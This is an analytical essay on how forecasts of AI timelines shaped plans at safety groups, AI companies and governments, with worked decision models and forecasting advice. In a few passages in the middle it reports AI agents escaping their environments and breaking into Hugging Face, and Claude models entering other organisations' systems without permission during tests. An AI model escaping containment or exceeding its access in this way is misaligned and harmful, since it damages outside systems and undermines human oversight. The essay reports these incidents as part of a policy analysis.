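The growth in the number of researchers and trainees suggests that the change went beyond rhetoric. According to Wiblin, interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in the five years to 2025. The training programme MATS had about 20 times as many places in 2026 as in its first cohort.

These numbers are evidence that the field grew, but not that it changed its work in response to shorter timelines. Much of the growth in interpretability came before Nanda's team changed course, and in December 2025 Google DeepMind thought most people in the field still preferred curiosity-driven research. The evidence that work was redirected comes from individual organisations. For example, MIRI cut its alignment research, and 80,000 Hours set aside 80% of its new material for AGI.

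None of these groups announced a return to its old plan when forecasts lengthened in 2025. Nanda's team published its change that December, and in February 2026 METR was "investing heavily in hiring". 80,000 Hours had justified its decision by saying that AGI by 2030 was plausible, without claiming it was likely. After their forecast lengthened, Metaculus members still gave AGI by April 2030 a roughly 30% chance, which is enough to count as plausible.

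An organization might keep its plan because the plan suits many possible AI timelines, or just because it is reluctant to change again so soon. To help show which was true, a reader called untanglerfish had asked 80,000 Hours to commit to returning to its broader work if AI investment fell below a stated amount, or if models failed a stated benchmark by 2030. 80,000 Hours had said it would identify signs that its strategy was going wrong, but it gave no thresholds in its announcement.

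## Did AI companies and governments act on shorter timelines?

Between 2023 and 2026, the leading AI companies and several governments changed their policies on advanced AI many times, but rarely because forecasts had changed. Most changes followed accidents, competition or politics. The table compares what some of them said about AI timelines with what they did.

| Body | Date it gave | What it did |
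|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | in March 2025, "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027 | dropped its promise to pause on its own (February 2026) |
| OpenAI | in October 2025, an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and an automated researcher by March 2028 | paused some work after AI agents escaped (August and September 2026), then proposed shared limits (November 2026) |
| UK government | none when it announced its AI institute | founded the institute (November 2023) |
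| European Commission | in May 2025, AI close to human reasoning by 2026 | argued for a more flexible long-term budget |
| US government | none in its September 2026 accord with AI companies | arranged early access to new models (June 2026) and signed the accord |

### Duties tied to abilities

AI companies tie their main safety duties to what a model can do rather than to a year. Anthropic published an early policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy required stricter safeguards against misuse and theft if a model passed a stated level of ability, such as being able to help make biological weapons. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had described levels 2 and 3 in detail but left the higher ones largely undefined because the models that would need them were still several generations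 away.

Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In the slightly softer original wording, which PC Gamer quotes, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work falls behind.

Tying a requirement to an AI capability suits uncertain timelines because the requirement takes effect whenever the capability arrives. A fixed deadline, such as "strong security by 2030", comes too late if AI improves quickly and wastes money if it improves slowly. People who disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive can accept the same capability-based policy, and it doesn't need rewriting each time the Metaculus median changes.

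Companies still need forecasts, because safeguards take time to build. Suppose a company thinks a dangerous ability has a 20% chance of arriving within two years and a 32% chance within three, and the safeguard takes two years to build. If the company starts now, there is a 20% chance that the ability arrives before the safeguard. Waiting a year raises that chance to 32%. If the ability does arrive first, a promise to pause requires the company to stop until the safeguard is ready, whereas a company that made no such promise may continue without it.

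### Anthropic's policy in practice

The policy did lead Anthropic to build new safeguards. It developed classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It activated its level 3 safeguards in May 2025, at what it considered a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and California, New York and the European Union later began requiring AI developers to publish such frameworks.

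The thresholds proved harder to apply than Anthropic had expected. By February 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but its results were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends. A company can use thresholds instead of predicting dates only if someone can tell when a model has crossed one, and faster progress leaves less time to find out.

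On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It said that ambiguous results made a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act, and that the political climate in the US had turned against regulation. It also doubted that any single company could meet the highest levels. A RAND report had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

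The approach of powerful AI probably mattered indirectly, though none of these reasons is a new forecast. In 2023, a promise about distant models required little of Anthropic. By 2026 it had to define the higher levels, and it saw that it could make compliance easy only by setting weak requirements, which it thought would defeat their purpose. Anthropic therefore weakened this commitment as the dangerous abilities came closer.

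In its place, Anthropic now publishes one list of safeguards it plans to adopt regardless of what others do, and another of safeguards it thinks the whole industry needs. It also sets public, nonbinding safety goals and grades its own progress. Every three to six months it publishes a report on the risks of its models, and in certain circumstances outside experts must review the report.

According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Anthropic's best defence is that a pause by one company might hand the lead to a less careful one. That was also true in 2023, when OpenAI and Google were already competitors. Anthropic had hoped that by the time the hardest thresholds came near, the dangers would be obvious and governments would help coordinate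 a response.

In May, an outside review by METR found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated AI research was low. Among other things, Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

The version of the policy in force since July 2026 has a threshold for such a speed-up, which Anthropic calls "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarises it, two conditions must hold:

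- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to more computing power or other inputs.

Anthropic's November 2026 securities filing said that the company "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. METR's estimate is just short of a doubling and too uncertain to settle the question. But the policy also counts acceleration that Anthropic expects, so the company need not wait for a measured doubling. Anthropic had faced the same ambiguity in biology, where less was at stake.

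Anthropic's wording in the filing is also hard to interpret. Companies that sell shares have a legal incentive to disclose any serious risk, so "may" could cover a wide range of probabilities. But they can also be sued for misleading investors, which makes the statement more credible than a remark in an interview.

Anthropic has also been revising the policy more often. It lists four versions between September 2023 and May 2025 and four more between February and May 2026, before the July version. Frequent revision lets a company correct mistakes, but it also makes each threshold less binding, because the company can change the threshold as its models approach it.

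### OpenAI's dates and the calls to slow down

OpenAI, unusually, has published target dates for its own research. In October 2025, Sam Altman said the company aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced it had met the first goal and was still aiming for the second. There is no fixed standard for an "intern", and OpenAI was judging its own work, so the announcement is weaker evidence than a forecast scored by someone else. Still, the dates show that the company was organising its research around a short timeline.

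Many people working at AI companies wanted a slower pace. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, signed a statement called "Pacing the frontier". Amodei published an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman backed independent auditors, safety evaluations and shared standards that September, but said that pacing did not mean stopping innovation. Altman also warned against concentrating power over AI in a few hands.

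Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI's AI agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier development. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI also paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

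On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. But in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they also called it imperative to continue building smarter AI.

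Altman and Brockman gave no number for the first limit and didn't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They did suggest that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. If OpenAI keeps to its schedule, the industry has about 16 months to settle these questions before OpenAI has its automated researcher.

### Can a company cap perplexity?

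Pachocki had proposed a measure for the limits a few days earlier. Perplexity comes from the same loss that the scaling laws of 2020 describe:

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 10 means that a model's predictions of the next token are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Under Pachocki's plan, companies would each adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

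This is another threshold policy, but it uses a number that a company can calculate exactly, which would remove some of the ambiguity that troubled Anthropic. But perplexity isn't itself dangerous, and companies would know when they had crossed a limit but not what their models could now do. Yudkowsky responded to OpenAI's graph of its scores by saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level.

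Perplexity also leaves out everything a model learns after its initial training on text. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 in a graph of OpenAI's data, although the models were released almost three years apart. If the graph is right, a limit set slightly below GPT-4's perplexity would have allowed most of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025, including its reasoning models. Toby Ord suspected that the graph's shape came from the way OpenAI measured perplexity, and OpenAI conceded that it had used only a small amount of test text.

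In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under such a cap. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52% as fast at a fixed perplexity as they did for the best models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the best models would otherwise gain 15 points in a year, models under a cap would gain about eight. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' models. The slowdown could also be smaller, because companies that couldn't improve the first stage of training would have a strong reason to spend more on the later ones.

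Perplexity is also hard to compare across companies, because each splits text into tokens in its own way. If a model gives two successive tokens a probability of 1/4 each, its perplexity on them is 4. If another company treats the same two as a single token, an equally good model gives it a probability of 1/16, for a perplexity of 16. Researchers can correct for this by measuring loss per letter of text, but scores would still depend on the test text.

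Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He valued loss as a research tool, but objected that a limit based on it would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Companies rarely share such figures, so the exchange was a step towards common measurements, though neither company had yet agreed to stop at a particular level.

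### Preparation or sales pitch?

One reading of these events is that the companies believe AGI is close and are seriously preparing for it. Another is that talk of imminent AGI helps them raise money and gives them an excuse to race, because a company that expects AGI soon can argue that it had better get there first.

The evidence for serious preparation is strongest where a company accepted a disadvantage. Anthropic built its level 3 safeguards without waiting for competitors. OpenAI said its September pause had "a real competitive cost", although outsiders can't easily check how large it was. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the perplexity scores gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Altman also delayed OpenAI's stock market listing until the company could "make confident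 safety decisions".

The companies' fundraising suggests the opposite. Basu adds that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, so the delay did not leave it short of funds. Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

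Critics also compared OpenAI's proposals with its lobbying. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's policy ideas from April 2026 were a real improvement on its earlier, vaguer ones, and praised its suggestions on auditing and incident reporting. But he pointed out that OpenAI executives were leading a political group that lobbies for industry-friendly policies. Downes (2026) dismissed the November proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits in *People must remain in control of the future*.

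The two readings can both be true of the same company. Executives who sincerely expect AGI within a few years, and trust themselves more than their competitors, have reasons to raise money, race and invest in safety all at once. So both fundraising and safety spending are weak evidence of what they believe. Better evidence is that both companies made limited sacrifices alone but asked for shared rules before making the larger sacrifice of a long pause. Still, both a sincere company and one that expected no agreement would ask for such rules. We could better tell them apart if a company named a specific limit while its own next model might still exceed it.

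### What governments responded to

The British government acted early without relying on a short timeline. When Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the AI Safety Institute in October 2023, he said that people need not lose sleep over losing control of AI. Some experts thought it would never happen, he said, but the consequences would be serious enough to prepare for anyway. According to the government's paper *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's mission was to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI, which is a sensible aim for a government that doesn't know when those advances will come. The chatbots of the previous year had clearly helped to put the subject on the government's agenda.

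Later changes at the institute did not correspond to changes in AI timelines. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and put more emphasis on crime and national security. At the time, the dates forecast for AGI were near the earliest yet published, so a government responding mainly to those forecasts would have had little reason to narrow its focus.

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, is a rare example of an official who used a shortened timeline to argue for a plan. In a May 2025 speech on the EU budget, she said that when officials negotiated the existing budget, they expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050, but they now expected it in 2026. She argued that the next budget needed to be more flexible because nobody could predict where innovation would lead by the end of it. Her date matched the earliest predictions by company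 heads, but her argument for flexibility would be almost as strong with a later one.

In the United States, competition with China has influenced policy more than any forecast of when AGI will arrive. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. By February 2026 Anthropic was complaining that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that discussions of safety had made little progress at the federal level.

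The federal government nevertheless took a larger role that June. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October 2026, describes an executive order that called for a voluntary framework in which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The article calls the result a licensing system in practice.

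Early access, like a capability threshold, works no matter when a powerful model arrives. Thirty days is enough for quick tests, but Anthropic's experience with biology suggests that quick tests can't answer the hardest questions. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, which makes it hard to tell whether officials had a timeline in mind.

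The next American measure, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, has a clearer cause. President Trump and the heads or senior executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects the accord's language on hacking to incidents that three of the signatories had disclosed. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission during tests.

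Under the accord, each company should monitor its models during training and use. An internal team, then an outside auditor, should check that the controls work. An independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and those meetings are an obvious place to debate perplexity.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves, although the text leaves room for future laws. David Sacks, his AI adviser, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

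## How should plans and forecasts respond to the next surprise?

Many forecast revisions since 2022 shifted ten or twenty percentage points of probability, even when the headline date moved by a decade. Whether a change of that size should alter a plan depends on what each alternative would achieve if AI came early or late, and on the money and effort needed to switch.

### When should a new forecast change a plan?

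Suppose a research group can run one of two projects. The quick one is worth 10 units if AGI arrives early, say by the end of 2029, and 2 if it arrives later. The slow one is worth nothing if AGI arrives early, because the group won't have finished it, and 6 if AGI arrives late. If p is the chance of early arrival, the expected values are

quick project = 10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 8p

slow project = 6(1 − p) = 6 − 6p

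The two projects are equally good when 14p = 4, so the quick one is better once p exceeds about 29%. At 30%, the group should choose the quick project even though the group's median date is still after 2029.

Most groups have already started a project. If changing projects sets a group back 1 unit through lost work and retraining, a group on the slow project should switch only when p is above 36%, and a group on the quick project only when p is below 21%. Between those values, both should keep their current plan. A setback of 2 units would widen this range to 14–43%.

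In three series of forecasts from this episode, a revision would seldom have mattered. The table applies the same invented payoffs to each series and subtracts 1 for switching plans.

| Forecaster | Meaning of "early" | Probability over time | Best project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | AI can fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 | 25%, 15%, 26% | slow throughout |
| Metaculus | AGI by April 2030 | 42%, 30%, 50% | quick throughout |
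| Kokotajlo | AGI by the end of 2027 | about 50%, 20%, 35–65% | quick, then slow, then quick again at 36% or more |

Only Kokotajlo's forecasts would have justified a switch. His first switch would have gained just 0.2 units after subtracting the loss from switching, and he would probably have had to take another loss to reverse it within a year.

When a forecast is likely to move again soon, waiting can be better than switching even outside the 21–36% range. Suppose p has risen to 40%, the group is still on the slow project, and next quarter's evidence is equally likely to move p to 60% or 20%. If the group switches now, it gains 3.4 units in the first case and loses 2 in the second by switching and then switching back, for an average gain of 0.7. If it waits, it gains 3.4 or nothing, for an average of 1.7. Switching now is better only if the delay would cut the quick project's early payoff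 by more than a third, which seems unlikely unless AGI is less than a year away.

People just starting out lose nothing by switching, so their threshold is 29%. A field can therefore respond to a new forecast mainly through new recruits and new grants, while most experienced people continue their current work.

A surprise can also change how valuable a project is. Open Philanthropy found technical safety research more valuable once better models made experiments more useful, and this would have been true whenever AGI arrived. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that even a research programme far from completion could be useful if AGI came early, because people could give it to AI systems to continue. If the slow project were then worth 3 units instead of nothing, the quick project would be better only if the chance of early AGI were above 36%. This assumes that the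 AI would be trustworthy enough to do the work and that someone would ask it to.

When a forecast is unstable, it may be best to choose a project that depends less on it. In its reply to titotal, the AI Futures Project advised people to look for plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty, including a scenario like *AI 2027*, and to avoid any that would backfire if they were badly wrong. In the example, a third project worth 6 units if AGI is early and 4.5 if it is late would be the best choice when the chance of early AGI is between 20% and 38%. It would never be the best project in hindsight, but it would remain the best choice after most revisions to the forecast.

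### Toby Ord's case for broad timelines

In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay from Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that people should spread their probability over a wide range of dates and plan for all of it, rather than pick a side in the debate between short and long timelines. Well-informed experts disagree, and a narrow forecast implies that nearly everyone who disagrees with it is wrong.

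Many of the experts have broad timelines. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo gave AGI a 28% chance of arriving during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that, and 24% later still. A plan for only the most likely term would ignore nearly two thirds of the probability. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% range is three to a hundred years away.

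Ord warns governments not to treat this uncertainty as permission to choose whichever date they like. He compares a government that does so to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Waiting for the uncertainty to clear is no better, because by then only the crudest responses will be available. He wants governments and universities to do more to prepare for early AI.

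He suspects that people who already work on AI safety have the opposite problem, and make plans that depend on AI arriving early rather than just preparing for that possibility. His example is writing a book, which takes about five years to have an effect. He gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving within five years, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to have an effect should still choose it about half the time after taking AI into account.

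Later AI would also arrive in a less familiar world. By 2035 there will be a different US president and perhaps different leading AI companies, and China may make its own advanced chips. Ord therefore advises people to be less enthusiastic about plans tailored to today's politics, and less willing to compromise their values to please whoever is in charge now. He also worries about forecasts that people remember as a single year. If that year passes without the predicted AI, the public may dismiss the forecasters, even those who had always thought it would probably arrive later.

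The 80% figure for the book leaves out what the author could have achieved with a quicker project. With a 20% chance of early AGI and the payoffs used above, the slow project is better, by 4.8 units to 3.6. But if the quick project were worth 30 units in the early case instead of 10, it would be better, by 7.6 to 4.8. So two people who agree on the probabilities can still disagree about whether to write the book if they value the quick project differently.

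### Where effort has the most influence

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *broad timelines* accepts that the range of dates is wide, but thinks most people should focus on the early ones. Fewer people are working on AI safety now than will be later, so each has more influence. It is also easier to plan for a world that has changed little, and the commenter expects early AI to be more dangerous, which leaves more risk to reduce. Work aimed at early AI tends to remain useful if AI comes late, more so than the reverse. The commenter also expects AI sooner than Ord does, giving a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five.

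The point about transfer can change which project is better. If the quick project were worth 4 units in the late case instead of 2, it would beat the slow project at any p above 17%, including Ord's 20%, even if nobody changed their forecast.

Another commenter disputes Ord's claim that AI safety professionals are already well prepared for early AI. The commenter thinks these professionals put too much effort into alignment research and too little into delaying AI. The commenter also thinks research on other problems almost never considers how anyone would solve them if timelines were short.

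The most detailed attempt to weigh these considerations is Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note presented as rough. It estimates how much good a given effort would do in worlds where AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, setting aside how likely each world is. Reducing the risk of an AI takeover is worth more the better the future would be without one, so the note multiplies the reduction in risk by the value of that future.

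The note estimates that this value is 30% to 50% higher in the 2035 world than in the 2027 world, mainly because a slower transition makes an extreme concentration of power less likely. It is 55% to 90% higher in the 2035 world than in the 2045 world, mainly because authoritarian governments would probably have more influence by 2045. A researcher who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 world would therefore do more good by working on the 2027 world only if she could cut the risk there by more than 1.3 to 1.5 points. If she also thought the 2035 world was twice as likely as the 2027 world, the threshold would rise to 2.6 to 3 points.

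Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately would plausibly meet the first of these conditions. Funders probably wouldn't, because new organisations take years to grow and a funder could not spend tens of billions of dollars effectively by the end of 2027. For other efforts to improve the future, such as preventing AI-enabled coups, Forethought favours focusing on worlds where AI is more than ten years away, because humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover in those worlds.

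These are guesses about politics decades from now, so the percentages deserve little weight. But the note gives a good reason to doubt that one target date suits everyone. An experienced safety researcher could reasonably concentrate on the next three years while a funder with the same forecast pays for training that will take ten. Ord reached a similar conclusion, since he was mainly concerned with the mix of work across the whole field.

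### Small, frequent revisions

The best evidence on how forecasters should revise their forecasts comes from a geopolitical forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) studied 515 people who each answered some of the tournament's 481 questions. Half the questions were open for 81 days or less. Forecasters could change their answers at any time, and made two forecasts per question on average, about 20 percentage points apart.

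The researchers used the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is

2 × (1 − probability given to what happened)²

A score of zero is perfect, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.5. To avoid judging updating habits and accuracy on the same forecasts, the researchers split the questions at random, measured each person's habits on one half, and scored their accuracy on the other. People who made small, frequent changes averaged 0.29, while those who made large, infrequent ones averaged 0.43. More frequent changes and smaller changes were each associated with better accuracy.

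This doesn't mean forecasters should shrink their revisions. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the forecasts with every change 30% smaller, the final answers were up to 4% less accurate. Making the changes 20% to 30% larger improved accuracy by only 0.3%. People who made small changes did well mostly because their first forecasts were good, so they had less to correct. People who revised often started with forecasts no better than anyone else's, but improved as the questions went on.

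The study also included an experiment in which about half the participants, chosen at random, took a one-hour course, as the researchers explain in Scientific American. The course taught them to start from how often similar events had happened and to combine several sources, but it did not tell them to make small changes to their forecasts. Trained forecasters were 8% to 10% more accurate than the others, and their changes were 12% smaller. The researchers attribute 29% of the gain in accuracy to the smaller changes, but that share is an estimate from a statistical model and does not follow from the random assignment alone.

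These findings may apply only partly to AGI forecasts. The tournament's forecasters soon learned how accurate they had been, while someone forecasting AGI may wait decades to find out. Atanasov and colleagues also caution that their results may not hold where news comes in a few highly informative steps, as in drug trials. AI news often comes this way, because months can pass between major models, and a single report caused most of the November 2026 revision.

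Whether a revision counts as small also depends on how much time is left. By Augenblick and Rabin's rule, the squared changes in a forecast that starts at 50% should add up to about 0.25 by the time the answer is known. If the evidence arrives evenly, the typical change is 8 percentage points a quarter over ten years, or 14 points a quarter over three. Forecasters should expect larger revisions as a deadline approaches, and larger still when the evidence arrives in bursts.

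The advice to make frequent revisions seems to carry over better than the advice to make small ones. Someone who checks the evidence every month will usually find that little has changed, but can still make a large revision when much has changed.

### Which habits would have helped?

Forecasters tried several ways to improve their revisions, including publishing on a schedule. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues tentatively planned to update their forecasts every quarter. A schedule makes forecasters report small changes and unwelcome ones, so the record doesn't consist only of dramatic reversals. Monthly updates would probably have picked up the success of coding agents in December 2025, which Kokotajlo's and Lifland's published medians did not reflect until April.

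METR's report on Anthropic came out on 5 November, between updates, so a quarterly schedule would have missed it. Lifland and colleagues published a revision five days later, warning that they had hurried and might have made errors. A schedule works best with an exception for major news. It also helps only if results are published promptly. AI Impacts took 21 months to publish its December 2024 survey, which came out just as AI was overtaking its forecast for mathematics.

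Extrapolating the odds of a right answer instead of the score itself would have corrected some forecasts made when benchmark scores were low, but it makes little difference in the middle of the range. The best score on FrontierMath rose from 24% just after o3 to about 41% at the end of 2025. Extending that trend to the end of 2026 gave 57% if the score kept rising in a straight line and 60% if the odds grew by the same factor again. AI reached 94% by September 2026. Both methods missed because progress sped up, which forecasters can't foresee by choosing a different scale.

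A scale is also useful only while researchers can still measure progress on it. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Wiblin reports that in March Paul Christiano, an AI researcher working for the US government, wrote in a personal capacity that there was no longer strong quantitative evidence against transformative AI coming soon, and that people were "flying blind". When an AI reaches the limit of a test, the result shows only that it is at least that good, so forecasters should widen their range of dates.

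Using several methods protects against a mistake in any one of them, but it protects less when the same people choose all the inputs, as the AI Futures Project's forecasters did in August 2026. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because their three methods agreed, but three months later METR's report prompted a large revision.

Shared errors make averaging much less useful. If each of n forecasts has a typical error of σ, and the errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of their average is

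σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n)

Suppose three methods are each typically wrong by 12 months. Averaging them reduces the typical error to about 7 months if their errors are unrelated, but only to about 11 months if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. In that case, the second and third methods add very little accuracy.

In November, Lifland and colleagues used more methods to forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher:

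| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| extend the uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |
| extend the automation of research tasks at Anthropic | late 2027 |
| extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

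These forecasts span about 16 months, but the true uncertainty is wider because they rely heavily on records from one company. If Anthropic's progress was unusual or METR overestimated it, several of the dates would be too early. The last method's predicted date also moved later when the team required the simulations to match one more data point, a 1.2-fold acceleration in May. Forecasts based on another company's records would add more information than another formula applied to Anthropic's.

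Grading old scenarios is useful because the forecaster can't change the prediction afterwards. Grading *AI 2027* showed that events were happening in roughly the scenario's order, but more slowly. It also gave the team a separate way to estimate dates. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that if progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the period from full automation of coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

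However, an average pace can hide the measure that matters most. AI's speed-up of research was well behind the scenario in February but seemed to be ahead of it by November. Part of that reversal may reflect a change in how the speed-up was measured, but a forecaster who relied on the 65% average would still have had no warning of it.

The grader also has to decide which predictions count and when one has failed. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a well-known 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It finds three major predictions on track, two open, two too early to judge, and one clearly wrong, which was that open-source models would fade. It also lists the evidence that would reverse each verdict, which makes it harder to defend a grade after the facts have changed.

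It also helps forecasters to write down in advance what would change their minds. In January 2026 Wiblin said he would be pretty shocked if AI research was fully automated in 2027. He could imagine it in 2028 if there were surprising breakthroughs, and found it plausible by 2029 or 2030. By July he thought such breakthroughs had happened, and he moved each estimate a year earlier. His earlier statement let listeners see how much he had changed his mind, but "surprising breakthroughs" is vague, so he had a lot of freedom to decide when to change it.

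People who make such lists may name the wrong evidence. Dwarkesh Patel had made learning on the job central to his forecast, and his median date for AI that learns on the job as easily as a person was 2032. Mowshowitz reports that by November 2026 Patel expected superintelligence by 2030. A forecaster who waited for on-the-job learning before changing her mind would have missed the rise of coding agents, which became useful without it.

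A stated probability is more flexible, because it shows how surprising any result should be. Suppose a forecaster had 75% confidence in a model that gave a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as METR's report implied, roughly as the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model did, and 25% confidence in a rival model that gave a 20% chance. The result was five times as likely under the rival, so the odds in the rival's favor should rise from 1:3 to 5:3, which raises her confidence in it to 63%. If the measurement is noisy enough that the result was only twice as likely under the rival, her confidence in it should rise to just 40%. METR's measurement was noisy, and METR's staff would not have been surprised if Anthropic's true pace was anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

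It also helps to write down which part of a forecast the evidence bears on. Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but by 22 November 2026 he was less comfortable with that position, partly because more computing power for experiments might explain some of the acceleration. He also noted that the findings didn't show what automated research would lead to. A forecaster with separate estimates for the automation of AI research and for the step from there to superintelligence could have revised only the first.

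Groups can set thresholds for their plans in the same way. In the two-project example, a group on the slow project could commit now to switching if its estimate of early arrival goes above 36%, and name someone to check the estimate each quarter. It could then ignore a revision from 22% to 34%, however much attention that received. The group would also need to review the payoffs from time to time, because the threshold depends on what it thinks each project is worth.
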